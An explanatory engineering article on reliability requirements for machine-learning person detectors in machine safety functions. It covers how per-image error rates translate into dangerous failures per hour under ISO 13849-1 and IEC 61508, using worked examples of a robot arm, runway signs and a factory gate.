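# Reliability requirements for machine-learning safety functions: false classifications per operating hour and performance over time

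## What does a failure rate per operating hour mean for a safety function?

A safety function is a function of a machine or vehicle that must act to keep a hazard from causing harm. Examples are a light curtain that halts a press when a hand breaks its beam and a system that stops a train short of an obstacle on the track. Engineers have long built safety functions from switches, relays and simple programmed logic, and the standards for them limit how often a function may fail dangerously per hour of operation. Manufacturers now also want to use cameras with machine-learning software, which learns from labelled example images to tell a person from an empty floor. Developers report this software's errors per image, so anyone checking it against the standards has to relate errors per image to dangerous failures per hour.

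For example, a robot arm might work in a factory hall without a fence. A camera above it watches the surrounding floor, and a computer passes each image to a trained classifier, which reports whether a person is present. If it reports a person, a contactor (a heavy-duty electrical switch) cuts the power to the drives and the arm stops. In *Machine Safety*, a course text from the Norwegian University of Science and Technology, Lundteigen (2026) defines a safety function end to end, from the sensor to the device that acts. The camera, computer, classifier and contactor therefore form one safety function. A limit on its failures covers all four, so the classifier may account for only a share of the allowed failures.

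*Functional safety of machine controls* (Hauke, Schaefer and colleagues, 2019), a handbook from the German accident insurers' research institute, describes a close counterpart among conventional machines, a paper-cutting guillotine with a light curtain that interrupts the cut when a second person reaches in. The light curtain only has to detect a broken beam, whereas the classifier has to identify what a picture contains.

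### Demands and failures

A demand is an occasion on which the safety function has to act. For the robot arm, that means a person coming near. Each continuous presence of a person, called an encounter, counts as one demand, however many images it spans. The demand rate is the number of demands per operating hour; suppose it is ten.

The classifier can miss a person who is there (a missed detection, or false negative) or report a person on an empty floor (a false alarm, or false positive). A false alarm stops the arm unnecessarily and interrupts production, but Jahanian (2025) notes in *SIL Allocation for Mitigation Safety Functions* that the safety metrics in the standards represent only dangerous failures. A dangerous failure leaves the safety function unable to act when a demand comes. A missed detection becomes a dangerous failure if it lasts long enough for the arm to reach the person.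 The conversion from images to hours has to account for how many missed images that takes.

Even for hardware, "dangerous" has two meanings. In *Calculation of PFH*, Rausand and Lundteigen distinguish a broad meaning, which covers every failure that leaves the function unable to act, from a narrow one, which covers only failures that lead to a hazardous event. Under the narrow meaning, a broken camera cable isn't counted if a self-test finds the break and stops the arm. If the machine instead keeps running until somebody repairs it, the demand rate matters a great deal. Rausand and Lundteigen put the chance of a demand arriving before the repair at about 14% for one demand a week and a repair time of 24 hours. With ten demands an hour, the next demand arrives after six minutes on average.

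Missed detections count toward the failure rate under either reading. An ordinary hardware self-test does not detect them, because the computer is working properly and the camera image is sharp even though the output is wrong.

### Two measures and their limits

IEC 61508, the general standard for the functional safety of electrical and electronic systems, defines two measures of dangerous failure. PFD, the average probability of a dangerous failure on demand, applies to safety functions with at most one demand a year. PFH, the average frequency of dangerous failures per hour, applies to functions that have more demands than that or work continuously.

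Lundteigen and Rausand, in *Demand Modes and Performance Measures for Reliability*, explain why rarely and frequently used safety functions need different measures. A rarely used function can sit in a failed state for months without harm, so what matters is the probability that it is in that state when a demand comes, known as the probability of failure on demand (PFD). Where demands are frequent, a dangerous failure may lead directly to a hazardous event, so what matters is how often the function fails. The exact position of the line between the two is harder to defend, and Hokstad's *Demand rate and risk reduction for safety instrumented systems* calls the distinction "somewhat arbitrary". Analog Devices' *Hardware Reliability Metrics* points out that the two scales meet at the line, which is one demand a year. If a year is rounded to 10,000 hours, a PFD of one in a hundred at that demand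 rate equals one dangerous failure in a million hours.

The standards sort functions into classes by these measures. IEC 61508 has four safety integrity levels (SIL), of which SIL 4 is the strictest. ISO 13849-1, the standard most machine builders use, has performance levels (PL) from a to e, of which e is the strictest. Both standards use the same PFH scale.

| PFH, dangerous failures per hour | SIL | PL | PFD for the same SIL, at most one demand a year |
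|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁵ to below 10⁻⁴ | none | a | none |
| 3 × 10⁻⁶ to below 10⁻⁵ | 1 | b | 10⁻² to below 10⁻¹ |
| 10⁻⁶ to below 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 1 | c | 10⁻² to below 10⁻¹ |
| 10⁻⁷ to below 10⁻⁶ | 2 | d | 10⁻³ to below 10⁻² |
| 10⁻⁸ to below 10⁻⁷ | 3 | e | 10⁻⁴ to below 10⁻³ |
| 10⁻⁹ to below 10⁻⁸ | 4 | none | 10⁻⁵ to below 10⁻⁴ |

According to Hauke and colleagues, with few exceptions only PFH matters for machinery, and SIL 4 does not occur there. They explain that a designer finds the required level with a decision tree in ISO 13849-1, which has three parameters: whether the likely injury is irreversible, whether people are exposed often (more than once every fifteen minutes, for instance), and whether they can still get out of the way. For the robot arm, the first two answers are yes. If the arm moves slowly enough for a person to step back, the tree leads to PL d, and the PFH has to stay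 below one in a million per hour. If it moves too fast for that, the tree leads to PL e, and the limit is ten times lower.

To qualify for a level, a safety function must meet requirements for design and engineering practice as well as stay below the level's maximum failure rate. For example, in IEC 61511, the version of the standard for the process industry, a SIL 2 function with frequent demands must still work after one hardware fault, whatever its calculated failure rate.

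A SIL is also hard to interpret without knowing whether it is based on PFD or PFH, because the same tolerated number of accidents can correspond to different SILs. *Whitepaper on the topic of how to manage safety instrumented functions (SIFs)* (Lundteigen, Håbrekke and Lee, 2025) explains that when a function is the only protection, the rate of hazardous events equals the demand rate times the PFD, or simply the PFH if that measure is used. Its example is a gas flare system with a mechanical relief device behind the safety function. At two demands a year the function needs a PFD of 0.005, which is SIL 2, and at twenty a year it needs 0.0005, which is SIL 3. Both give 0.01 failures a year, or about 1.1 × 10⁻⁶ per hour, which is only SIL 1 on the PFH scale.

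### What one in a million per hour promises

PFH used to stand for "probability of a dangerous failure per hour". The 2010 edition of IEC 61508 replaced "probability" with "average frequency" and kept the abbreviation, but the older wording is still common. Brissaud and Lanternier (2009), in *Les probabilités de défaillance comme indicateurs de performance des barrières techniques*, show that confusing the two has consequences. Unlike a probability, a frequency has the unit "per hour" and can exceed one. They also found that for a system that is not repaired between tests, the average frequency can fall as the test interval grows, so testing less often would appear to improve the SIL. They propose reading PFH as the probability that a function that works now will fail within the next hour. When failure rates are low and fairly steady, the two readings give nearly the same number.

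With a constant rate λ, Rausand and Lundteigen model the failures as a Poisson process, in which the expected number of failures in t hours is λt and the chance of none is e^(−λt). Suppose the robot arm runs day and night with a rate of exactly one dangerous failure per million hours. Over twenty years, or 175,200 hours, the expected number of failures is 0.18 and the chance of at least one is about 16%. A million hours is 114 years, but the first failure may come in the first week. The chance of getting through the full million hours without a failure is only 37%, and the chance of two or more is 26%.

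A thousand such arms would together produce about nine dangerous failures a year. A leaflet from Pepperl+Fuchs, a manufacturer of industrial sensors, translates SIL 2 as "Max. 1 dangerous failure per 1 000 000 hours". This is fair shorthand for the average but wrong as a statement about one device, because the definition doesn't limit how many failures a single device can have in that time.

The rate is also an average over time. Lundteigen and colleagues report that IEC 62061, the other main standard for machine controls, bases the averaging period on the useful life of the components, which may be as much as twenty years. A function can meet the limit on average and still fail far more often than the limit allows during some hours, for example at night.

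### Random faults and systematic failures

For hardware, a designer calculates the PFH from component data. Lundteigen gives the example of a circular saw whose contactor is rated at two million cycles, the point by which 10% of such contactors have failed dangerously. At 365 operations a year, this gives a mean time to dangerous failure of about 54,800 years, or 2.1 × 10⁻⁹ dangerous failures per hour. The designer adds up the rates of the components in the chain and allows for redundancy, self-tests and common-cause failures, in which one cause disables several parts together.

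Such a calculation covers random hardware failures. IEC 61508-4 defines these as failures that occur at a random time and result from degradation of the hardware. A systematic failure is related "in a deterministic way to a certain cause", and only a change to the design, the manufacturing process, the operating procedures or similar factors can remove it. Morgan (2018) discusses these definitions in *Systematic and random error in systems*, on a mailing list for safety engineers. He finds the first definition incomplete and gives the example of stray photons that flip a bit in memory. The distinction between random and systematic failures is therefore debatable even for ordinary electronics.

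The standards address systematic failures through requirements for the development process, and do not normally require a calculated rate for them. These requirements cover specification, design, review, testing and change management, and become stricter at higher levels. This approach is reasonable for conventional software because a programmer who finds a fault can correct it, and the aim is to leave none.

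A misclassification does not fit well into either category, random or systematic. The classifier does not wear out, its trained parameters are fixed, and the same image always produces the same output, so the cause of a missed detection lies in the training data or the design. The failure is therefore systematic by the definition above. The technical report ISO/TR 12489, as quoted in the IADC Lexicon's *Random Failure* entry, states that systematic failures occur with a probability of one when certain conditions are met. But the misses look random to an observer in the factory hall. They come at irregular times, without warning or visible pattern, because people walk up to the arm at irregular times and in varying clothes, postures and light.

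Misclassifications contribute to the actual risk, because the tolerable frequency of accidents depends on the harm, whatever the cause. The text of the standards can defensibly be read as excluding misclassifications from the PFH limit and requiring only a careful development process. But careful development cannot remove a classifier's errors the way it can remove a programming fault. National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) states that perception systems built with machine learning will never be perfect and that the design of the whole system has to allow for this. Because some errors are certain to remain, their rate has to be quantified. Brissaud and Lanternier set some precedent for this by proposing to include a probability of systematic failure in the overall figure for conventional equipment.

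### The operational profile

A failure rate per operating hour has to come with a description of use. Suppose the robot's classifier misses every person who kneels in grey overalls in front of the grey conveyor, and misses nobody else. Its failure rate then equals the rate at which that scene occurs, so the same software can have very different failure rates in different plants. In a plant where the scene occurs once in ten years of continuous operation, the rate is about 1.1 × 10⁻⁵ per hour. In a plant where somebody kneels there to clear a jam once in every eight-hour shift, it is 0.125 per hour, about 11,000 times higher.

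The general form is a sum over situations. If situation i occurs fᵢ times per hour and the classifier fails in a share mᵢ of those occurrences, then

failure rate = f₁m₁ + f₂m₂ + f₃m₃ + …

The shares m are properties of the classifier, while the frequencies f depend on where it is used. The f values make up the operational profile, which describes how often each situation occurs in real use. The sum can't be calculated without them, so a classifier's failure rate is undefined unless its operational profile is specified.

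Hardware failure rates also depend on use, but more simply. If the contactor from the saw switches ten times an hour instead of once a day, the same formula gives about 5 × 10⁻⁷ per hour. A single contactor without monitoring would then take up half of what PL d allows for the whole chain. To correct the figure, the designer only needs to know how often the contactor switches in the factory, which can be counted. The classifier's rate depends on the mixture of people, clothing, postures, objects and light, and nobody can be sure of having listed every situation.

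The dependence is also worse than the formula alone shows, because large m values tend to occur with small f values. The National Academies explain that machine learning keeps the overall error low by favouring common cases, and makes more mistakes in uncommon ones. When the uncommon cases become frequent, the error rate rises. Their example is a medical imaging system trained on data from a university hospital and then used in a hospital with a different mix of patients. The same problem applies to a robot arm moved from a day shift of trained operators to a hall with visitors and cleaning staff.

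The same caution applies when a manufacturer pools operating hours from many sites to estimate one rate. A frequency makes sense only if the cases come from the same random experiment. Brissaud and Lanternier doubt that this holds even for ordinary safety equipment, because the units in a population often differ greatly. For example, ten thousand operating hours at a robot arm that people rarely approach provide little evidence about the failure rate at an arm in a busy aisle.

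## What counts as one false classification, and how does an error per image become a rate per hour?

A limit of "one false classification per hour" means little unless it defines what counts as a false classification. If each wrong image counts, a classifier that receives ten images a second, or 36,000 an hour, is allowed an error rate of 2.8 × 10⁻⁵, far lower than that of any detector described below. If each overlooked person counts, then at ten encounters an hour the classifier may overlook one person in ten. If each dangerous failure counts, one per hour exceeds the PL d limit for the robot arm by a factor of a million.

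### Wrong images, missed encounters, dangerous failures and accidents

Suppose each person stays near the robot arm for twenty seconds. Each encounter then fills 200 images, and ten encounters fill 2,000 of the 36,000 images in an hour. A classifier that misses 1% of the images with a person in them makes twenty errors an hour. If these are spread evenly, two per encounter, the arm stops every time, at most a fifth of a second late. But the errors may instead be concentrated on one kind of person. Over ten hours there are 200 of them, enough to cover one person's whole visit. The same 1% error rate is therefore compatible with no missed encounters or with one every ten hours, a rate of 0.1 per hour, which is 100,000 times the PL d limit.

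However, an encounter counts as missed if the classifier has not recognised the person by the last moment at which a stop would still come early enough. If that moment is one second, or ten images, after the person first appears, ten misses in a row from the start make a missed encounter, even if the classifier recognises the person in the eleventh image.

*Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) gives figures for a car approaching a stopped car. A tracker, which is software that stores objects detected in earlier images, bridges short gaps in detection, so eight consecutive misses have no consequence. After nine, the tracker no longer tracks the stopped car, and five further misses, fourteen in total, lead to a crash. Only misses inside a defined region of the image count as hazardous.

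*The missing link* (2021) proposes performance measures that count only errors fitting a pattern that a safety analysis has traced to a particular hazard. Common measures such as recall, the share of real objects that a detector finds, count every deviation from the correct labels as an error. Two detectors with equal recall can differ widely on the proposed measures.

A missed encounter becomes a dangerous failure of the whole safety function unless something else in the chain, such as a second sensor, stops the arm. The function can also fail dangerously when the classifier is right, for example if the contactor's contacts weld together. Even then, an accident happens only if the moving arm reaches the person and the person fails to get away. *Assignment of safety integrity requirements* therefore has separate parameters for the demand rate, the probability of a hazardous event, exposure,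 and the chance of avoiding harm.

In a car, other components and the traffic situation can mask a perception error and prevent a collision. *MTBF Model for AVs* (2022) models this masking with driving data from German highways and concludes that an average of a million hours between collisions requires a perception error rate below 10⁻⁵. That figure depends on how often highway traffic conditions mask errors, so it shouldn't be applied to a robot arm.

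The limits in the standards apply to dangerous failures, the third of these events. Where the decision tree in ISO 13849-1 leads to PL d instead of PL e, the lower level already reflects that most people would move out of the way in time. A designer who also reduces the calculated failure rate for this reason counts the same effect twice.

### From encounters to hours

The conversion itself is short. Let D be the demand rate in encounters per hour and p the probability that the function misses an encounter. In t hours, Dt encounters occur on average, and the function misses Dpt of them. If every missed encounter counts as a dangerous failure, then

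dangerous failures per hour = D × p

To keep this below a limit of L per hour, the function needs

p < L / D

For the robot arm at PL d, L is 10⁻⁶ failures per hour and D is ten encounters per hour, so the function may miss at most one encounter in ten million. Checking the units shows whether a calculation is sound. Multiplying encounters per hour by failures per encounter gives failures per hour, so an error rate per image cannot be either factor.

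The result holds for the average even if missed encounters come in clusters, because clustering does not change the expected number. The average does depend on the mix of encounters, since p is averaged over everyone who approaches the arm, weighted by how often each situation occurs. D × p therefore equals the sum of f × m over all situations in the operational profile.

| Encounters per hour | PL b (L = 10⁻⁵) | PL c (L = 3 × 10⁻⁶) | PL d (L = 10⁻⁶) | PL e (L = 10⁻⁷) |
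|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.125 (one per eight-hour shift) | 8 × 10⁻⁵ | 2.4 × 10⁻⁵ | 8 × 10⁻⁶ | 8 × 10⁻⁷ |
| 1 | 10⁻⁵ | 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻⁷ |
| 10 | 10⁻⁶ | 3 × 10⁻⁷ | 10⁻⁷ | 10⁻⁸ |
| 60 | 1.7 × 10⁻⁷ | 5 × 10⁻⁸ | 1.7 × 10⁻⁸ | 1.7 × 10⁻⁹ |

*Permitted probability of missing an encounter, L/D.*

These values cover the whole safety function, so if the designer reserves half of L for the hardware, the classifier's share is half of each value.

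The table also shows that a classifier's contribution to PFH, unlike hardware's, grows in proportion to traffic, because a classifier can only miss people who are there. A camera cable that breaks once in a million hours contributes the same PFH whether one person an hour passes or sixty. But if the plant opens a new walkway past the arm and encounters rise from one an hour to ten, a classifier that just met PL d now causes ten times the permitted failures, even though its software hasn't changed. A requirement for the classifier therefore has to state the demand rate as well as the limit.

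### The criterion in IEC TS 62998-1

The same relation stands in IEC TS 62998-1, a 2019 technical specification for sensors that protect people at machines. Its scope includes telling people from other objects by classification, according to BSI's *safety of machinery safety related sensors used for the protection of persons*. Morikawa and Matsubara (2020), in *Safety design concepts for statistical machine learning components*, take the criterion from the specification and propose it for machine learning. They write it as

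P > 1 − L/D

where L is the upper limit of the PFH and D the "operation request rate", that is, the demand rate. P is the probability that the sensor's output is good enough to be safe, so 1 − P corresponds to p above.

The specification also gives fixed minimum values of P for six performance classes, A to F. Morikawa and Matsubara match class E to SIL 3 and give its minimum as 1 − 2.5 × 10⁻⁸. Since SIL 3 has an upper limit of 10⁻⁷ per hour, this value implies four demands an hour. If the other classes follow the remaining levels in order, each value implies a plausible demand rate too:

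| Performance class | Permitted value of 1 − P | Presumed limit L per hour | Implied demand rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.4 × 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁴ (PL a) | one a day |
| B | 1.0 × 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻⁵ (PL b) | one an hour |
| C | 3.0 × 10⁻⁶ | 3 × 10⁻⁶ (PL c) | one an hour |
| D | 2.5 × 10⁻⁷ | 10⁻⁶ (PL d) | four an hour |
| E | 2.5 × 10⁻⁸ | 10⁻⁷ (PL e, SIL 3) | four an hour |
| F | 2.5 × 10⁻⁹ | 10⁻⁸ (SIL 4) | four an hour |

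The last two columns are a reconstruction, except for the match between class E and SIL 3. The reconstruction fits the contents list of IEC's *Safety of machinery* (2019), which lists an annex on the demand rates behind the related limits for loss of detection through environmental influences.

The fixed values imply a demand rate, and anyone who uses them should compare it with the real one. Suppose the robot arm needs PL e and meets the class E value exactly. At ten encounters an hour, it has 2.5 × 10⁻⁷ dangerous failures per hour, which is two and a half times the limit. Using the general formula with the arm's own D avoids this problem.

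Morikawa and Matsubara illustrate the criterion with a learned distance measurement whose errors follow a normal distribution. P is then the share of readings that fall within a safe range around the true distance. For class E, that range has to extend about 5.6 standard deviations to either side, and it is hard to be confident that real errors follow a normal distribution that far out. The share of readings equals the share of demands only if a single reading decides each demand, which is usually not the case with a camera that takes ten images a second. Morikawa and Matsubara rate the method as cheap but note a lack of experience with it, and they want each industry to discuss whether it suits machine learning.

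The criterion looks likely to remain after the specification is revised. The draft of a full international standard, IEC's *Varnost strojev* (2026, Slovenian edition), again lists minimum decision probabilities for high demand rates. Voting on the draft closed on 1 May 2026, and publication is planned for September 2027.

### Nine images or eleven

The conversion is easy to get wrong in practice. *Dependable Person Detection using AI in Industrial Environments*, a white paper by Kurzidem, Matic-Flierl and colleagues from the German research institute Fraunhofer IKS, describes a case very similar to the robot arm example. Three ceiling cameras in a laboratory hall monitor an arm that must stop when a person comes near but may keep working when a driverless transport vehicle passes.

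The test set contained 2,520 images with 7,532 annotated persons, about three per image. The detector missed 1,897 of these people, a miss rate of 0.2518. Kurzidem and colleagues deliberately included difficult cases, such as people who were partly hidden or fully covered by clothing, so the rate is higher than it would be for ordinary passers-by and isn't an average over an operational profile. The rate is also per annotated person. The arm stops if the detector finds anyone in the image, so the rate applies most directly to people who approach alone.

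Kurzidem and colleagues chose PL b as the requirement, fewer than 10⁻⁵ dangerous failures per hour. A miss rate of a quarter is far from that, so they proposed combining consecutive images. If the detector misses a person in one image with probability 0.2518, and the images are independent, it misses the person in all n consecutive images with probability 0.2518ⁿ. They set this below 10⁻⁵ and solved for n. Eight images give 1.6 × 10⁻⁵ and nine give 4.1 × 10⁻⁶, so they concluded that nine images satisfy the requirement.

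The left side of this inequality is a probability per encounter, and the right side is a rate per hour. Comparing them directly is valid only if the demand rate is about one encounter per hour, although nine images are enough for up to 2.4 encounters per hour. At the ten encounters per hour assumed for the robot arm, nine images lead to 4.1 × 10⁻⁵ dangerous failures per hour, four times the PL b limit. The permitted probability per encounter at that demand rate is L/D = 10⁻⁶. Ten images give 1.02 × 10⁻⁶, which is slightly too high, so eleven are needed.

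At ten images a second, using eleven images instead of nine increases the time from 0.9 to 1.1 seconds. Kurzidem and colleagues assume a walking speed of 1.6 metres per second, so a person walks 1.44 metres in 0.9 seconds and 1.76 metres in 1.1 seconds. The camera has to cover an extra 0.32 metres of floor, or the arm has to move more slowly.

By the same reasoning, PL d needs twelve images and PL e needs fourteen, only three more than PL b, although the limit for PL e is a hundred times stricter. This is implausible for a detector that misses a quarter of the people in its test set. The result comes almost entirely from the assumption that the detector's misses are independent from one image to the next.

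Kurzidem and colleagues state that the combination works only if the samples are statistically independent, which they equate with the absence of systematic errors. But they also show two systematic errors of their detector, one with a person bending down to tie a shoe and one with a person whose body is hidden behind a carried box. By their condition, the nine images do not yet demonstrate PL b for this detector. They conclude that it needs another round of development, with several camera views and a conventional motion detector as a fallback.

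The calculation also assumes that the arm stays still once it has stopped. If it instead restarts automatically whenever nine images in a row show nobody, and each person stays for a minute, or 600 images, then nine consecutive misses at any point in that minute would restart the arm beside the person. Even with independent images, this has a probability of about 1.8 × 10⁻³ per encounter, over 400 times the probability of missing the person on arrival. At ten encounters an hour, it would happen about once every 55 hours. A restart button outside the danger zone removes most of this risk if the person pressing it can see the zone. The choice between automatic and manual restart can therefore matter more than the difference between nine images and eleven.

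### The same conversion for runway signs and a factory gate

Pai (2025), in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, examines a camera system that warns pilots when a taxiing aircraft approaches a No Entry sign. The safety assessment allows 4 × 10⁻⁴ failures per flight from missed signs. An aircraft meets two such signs per flight on average, so Pai halves the figure to 2 × 10⁻⁴ per sign. This is L/D, with both L and D measured per flight instead of per hour.

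Pai then derives a requirement for single images. The system has time for twelve images of a sign and confirms the sign if at least six of them contain a detection. If misses were independent between images, the network could miss the sign in up to 12.4% of images without exceeding the limit. Pai sets the requirement at 10%, which under the same assumption gives about 5 × 10⁻⁵ missed signs, a quarter of what the limit allows.

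Pai acknowledges that successive video images are not independent, and accepts the independent model for setting the requirement but not for verifying that the finished system meets it. A network that misses every tenth sign in all twelve images, and makes no other errors, meets the 10% requirement per image but exceeds the limit per sign by a factor of 500. The figure per image is useful to the people who train the network, but acceptance has to be based on complete encounters with signs.

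The demand rate can determine whether an error rate is acceptable, as a student thesis shows. Ericsson Klein and Alverstedt Karlsson (2026) wrote *Functional safety approval of an AI-based person-detecting safety product* at Chalmers University of Technology with the Swedish research institute RISE. They built a prototype that unlocks a gate to a rotating machine for authorised people. The dangerous error is a false acceptance, in which the system takes an unauthorised person for an authorised one. The thesis sets a target of at most 1% false acceptances and assigns PL c to the authentication function.

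PL c allows 3 × 10⁻⁶ dangerous failures per hour. With a false acceptance rate of 1%, unauthorised attempts can therefore occur at most about once every 3,300 hours, or two to three times a year. Ericsson Klein and Alverstedt Karlsson expect about ten uses of the gate a year and infer at most one false acceptance in ten years. One in ten years is 1.1 × 10⁻⁵ per hour, nearly four times the PL c limit. The estimate is pessimistic in one respect, since it treats every use as an unauthorised attempt. If only two of the ten uses are unauthorised, a 1% false acceptance rate meets the limit.

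The risk also depends on whether the 1% applies to an attempt or to an image. The prototype classifies about ten images a second and allows up to fifteen seconds for authentication, so an unauthorised person may get 150 chances. If each image carried an independent 1% risk of false acceptance, and a single acceptance opened the gate, the person would get in with a probability of 78%. More images therefore make the dangerous error more likely at the gate, although they make the robot arm safer, because one correct detection is enough to stop it.

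### False alarms per hour

For missed detections, the conversion starts from encounters, because only an image with a person in it can produce a missed detection. False alarms mostly come from images of empty scenes, which are far more common. The floor around an arm in a quiet corner of the hall is empty almost all the time, so nearly all of the 36,000 images an hour can trigger a false alarm. With an error rate of 10⁻⁵ per image and independent errors, this gives 0.36 false alarms an hour, or about three per eight-hour shift. The classifier would need an error rate of about 4 × 10⁻⁸ per image to have only one false alarm a month in continuous operation.

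Dependence between images reduces the number of false alarms here. If a reflection on the floor causes misclassifications for ten seconds at a time, each run of a hundred misclassified images causes only one stop. The same error rate of 10⁻⁵ per image then produces one false alarm in about 280 hours.

Objects mistaken for people also add to the count, and these errors should again be counted per encounter. In the hall of Kurzidem and colleagues, transport vehicles pass the arm and must not stop it. If thirty vehicles pass each hour and the classifier mistakes 1% of them for people, the arm stops needlessly about once every three hours, however well the classifier handles an empty floor. The fallback, a motion detector, could add to these stops. It reacts to a crouching person whom the classifier overlooks, but it will also react to a vehicle unless other software tells the two apart.

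*On the Properness of Incorporating Binary Classification Machine Learning Algorithms* (Gharib, Zoppi and Bondavalli, 2022) explains that a classifier computes a numerical score and then compares it with a threshold to reach a yes or no. A developer can move the threshold to reduce one kind of error, but this increases the other kind. The table below shows this trade-off for an invented classifier that reports a person whenever the score exceeds the threshold. Its scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and their mean is 0 for empty images and 6 for images with a person.

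| Threshold | False alarms per empty image | False alarms per hour | Missed share of images with a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.3 × 10⁻² | 819 | 0.003% |
| 3 | 1.4 × 10⁻³ | 49 | 0.14% |
| 4 | 3.2 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.1 | 2.3% |
| 5 | 2.9 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.01 | 16% |

*Invented classifier, 36,000 independent images of an empty floor per hour.*

At a threshold of 3, the classifier raises a false alarm every 74 seconds in the factory, even though its two error rates are equal and look balanced on a test set with as many empty images as occupied ones. At a threshold of 5, the arm stops needlessly only about once every four days, but the classifier misses one in six images of a person. Changing the threshold reduces one error rate but increases the other. Better training can reduce both by moving the two groups of scores further apart.

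Combining images involves the same trade-off. The rule behind the nine or eleven images stops the arm as soon as one image is classified as showing a person, so every false positive stops it too. Pai's rule of six detections in twelve images tolerates up to five false detections, but the network must recognise a real sign in at least six of the twelve images instead of just one.

The PFH limit covers only dangerous failures, so it does not determine how low to set the threshold. By that measure alone, the best threshold would be so low that the arm never moves. The limit for false alarms has to come from the people who run the machine. Ericsson Klein and Alverstedt Karlsson limited their gate's false rejection rate to 5%, which at ten uses a year means five wrongly refused entries in ten years. A limit for the robot arm should be a number of needless stops per shift or per week, because that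 is what operators experience.

False alarms can also be a safety problem, depending on how people respond to them. Gharib and colleagues regard missed detections as the direct trigger of accidents and false positives mainly as a loss of availability, but they grant that false positives can indirectly lead to unsafe situations. Bypassing is the most obvious route at a machine, because an operator who has to restart the arm several times a shift for no visible reason has a motive to switch the camera off. An annex of the IEC specification lists both bypassing and loss of the safety function as ways faults and errors create additional risk.

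As a rough calculation, suppose operators switch the camera off for 1% of the operating time. At ten encounters an hour, people then approach an unprotected arm 0.1 times an hour, which is 100,000 times the rate of missed encounters that PL d permits. People who know that the camera is off will probably be more careful, but a visitor may not know. Even so, lowering the threshold to cut the miss probability from 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁸ would do more harm than good if the extra false alarms led anyone to disable the function for even a few minutes a year.

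A robot arm that halts without cause is in its safe state, but a car that brakes hard on an open road for an obstacle that isn't there may cause a rear-end collision. Such a false alarm is a hazardous event and needs its own hourly limit in the risk assessment, next to the limit for missed detections. In Pai's fault tree for the runway system, a missing alert and an alert without cause are both malfunctions, under a joint limit of 10⁻³ per flight hour. The network requirements Pai has derived so far cover only missed signs, which is why Pai describes them as too optimistic.

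## Can several images or several sensors make a weak classifier reliable?

The Fraunhofer calculation took a detector that misses a quarter of the people in its test set and reached PL b by raising the miss rate to the ninth power. Multiplying miss rates this way is correct only if a miss on one image doesn't change the chance of a miss on the next. Two images taken a tenth of a second apart show the same person in the same clothes and nearly the same posture and light, so a classifier that misses the person in one image will probably miss them in the next.

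### Nine images of one person

How much this matters depends on why the classifier misses people. Suppose three classifiers each miss 25% of the images in a test set. The first makes independent misses. The second's misses tend to persist until the person turns or steps into better light, so after one miss it misses the next image with probability 0.9. The third never recognises 1% of people in their posture or clothing, and its other misses are independent.

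| Images in a row | Time | Distance walked | Independent misses | Persistent misses | Blind spot for 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 s | 0.16 m | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 0.3 s | 0.48 m | 0.016 | 0.20 | 0.024 |
| 9 | 0.9 s | 1.44 m | 3.8 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.11 | 0.010 |
| 30 | 3 s | 4.8 m | 9 × 10⁻¹⁹ | 0.012 | 0.010 |
| 100 | 10 s | 16 m | 6 × 10⁻⁶¹ | 7 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.010 |

*Probability of missing the person in every image so far, at ten images a second and a walking speed of 1.6 metres per second.*

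After nine images, the results differ by a factor of up to 28,000, although the three classifiers have the same error rate per image. At ten encounters an hour, the classifier with persistent misses overlooks about one person an hour. It would need 119 images to reach the miss probability of 10⁻⁶ per encounter that PL b requires at this demand rate. Capturing them takes twelve seconds, and in that time a person walks 19 metres, which is more than the length of most robot cells.

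A faster camera hardly helps. Suppose each miss has a 90% chance of lasting another tenth of a second, however many images the camera takes in that time. Raising the rate from ten to a hundred images a second gives the classifier ninety images in 0.9 seconds instead of nine, but reduces the chance of missing the person in all of them only from 0.108 to 0.098.

Taking more images cannot bring the miss rate of the classifier with the blind spot below 1%, which is 100,000 times what PL d permits at ten encounters an hour. It also requires a larger monitored zone, because the zone must cover the distance the person moves while the system takes the images as well as while the arm brakes.

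A developer can tell the three cases apart by recording complete encounters and plotting the share of people still missed after each successive image. With each image, this share falls by a factor of four if misses are independent and by a tenth if they are persistent. A curve that levels off suggests a blind spot, but the recordings can only reveal one if they include people the classifier cannot recognise. A random sample of a hundred people has a 37% chance of including nobody from the unrecognisable 1%, and filming the same hundred for longer does not change that.

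### Why separate channels fail together

A second sensor observes the person at the same moment as the first, so it adds no waiting time. Each sensor with its own software forms a channel, and the machine stops if either channel reports a person. Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021), in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help*, derive how often both channels miss. If each has the miss rate p, and ρ is the correlation between their misses (0 if they are independent, 1 if they always occur together), then

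probability that both miss = p² + ρp(1 − p)

If each channel misses 1% of people (p = 1%) and the channels' errors are independent, both miss the same person in one case out of 10,000. A correlation of only 0.01 between their errors doubles that rate. A correlation of 0.6 makes it about sixty times higher, and the second channel then detects only about 40% of the people the first one misses.

Research on conventional software explains the correlation. In a 1986 experiment, Knight and Leveson found that programs written by separate teams to the same specification did not fail independently, contrary to what engineers in the 1980s had hoped. *Independent Verification Paths Are Not Independent* (2026) summarises the theory developed by Eckhardt and Lee (1985) and Littlewood and Miller (1989), which is that failures are correlated because some inputs are hard for everyone.

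Eckhardt and Lee's model assigns each input x a difficulty θ(x), the probability that a version fails on x if a team develops it by the given process. Two teams that never talk to each other produce versions that both fail on x with probability θ(x)². Averaged over all inputs, this gives

probability that both fail = (mean of θ)² + variance of θ

The first term is the value we would get if the versions were independent. The variance is positive unless all inputs are equally hard, so separately developed versions are independent on each single input but not over the mixture of inputs.

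For example, suppose 99% of people are easy to recognise, so that a network misses one in a thousand of them, and 1% are hard, so that it misses nine in ten. The overall miss rate is 1%. Two such networks, trained separately, would both miss the same 0.81% of people, which is 81 times as many as if their misses were independent. With three networks, all three would still miss 0.73% of people, and in both cases nearly everyone missed would be from the hard 1%.

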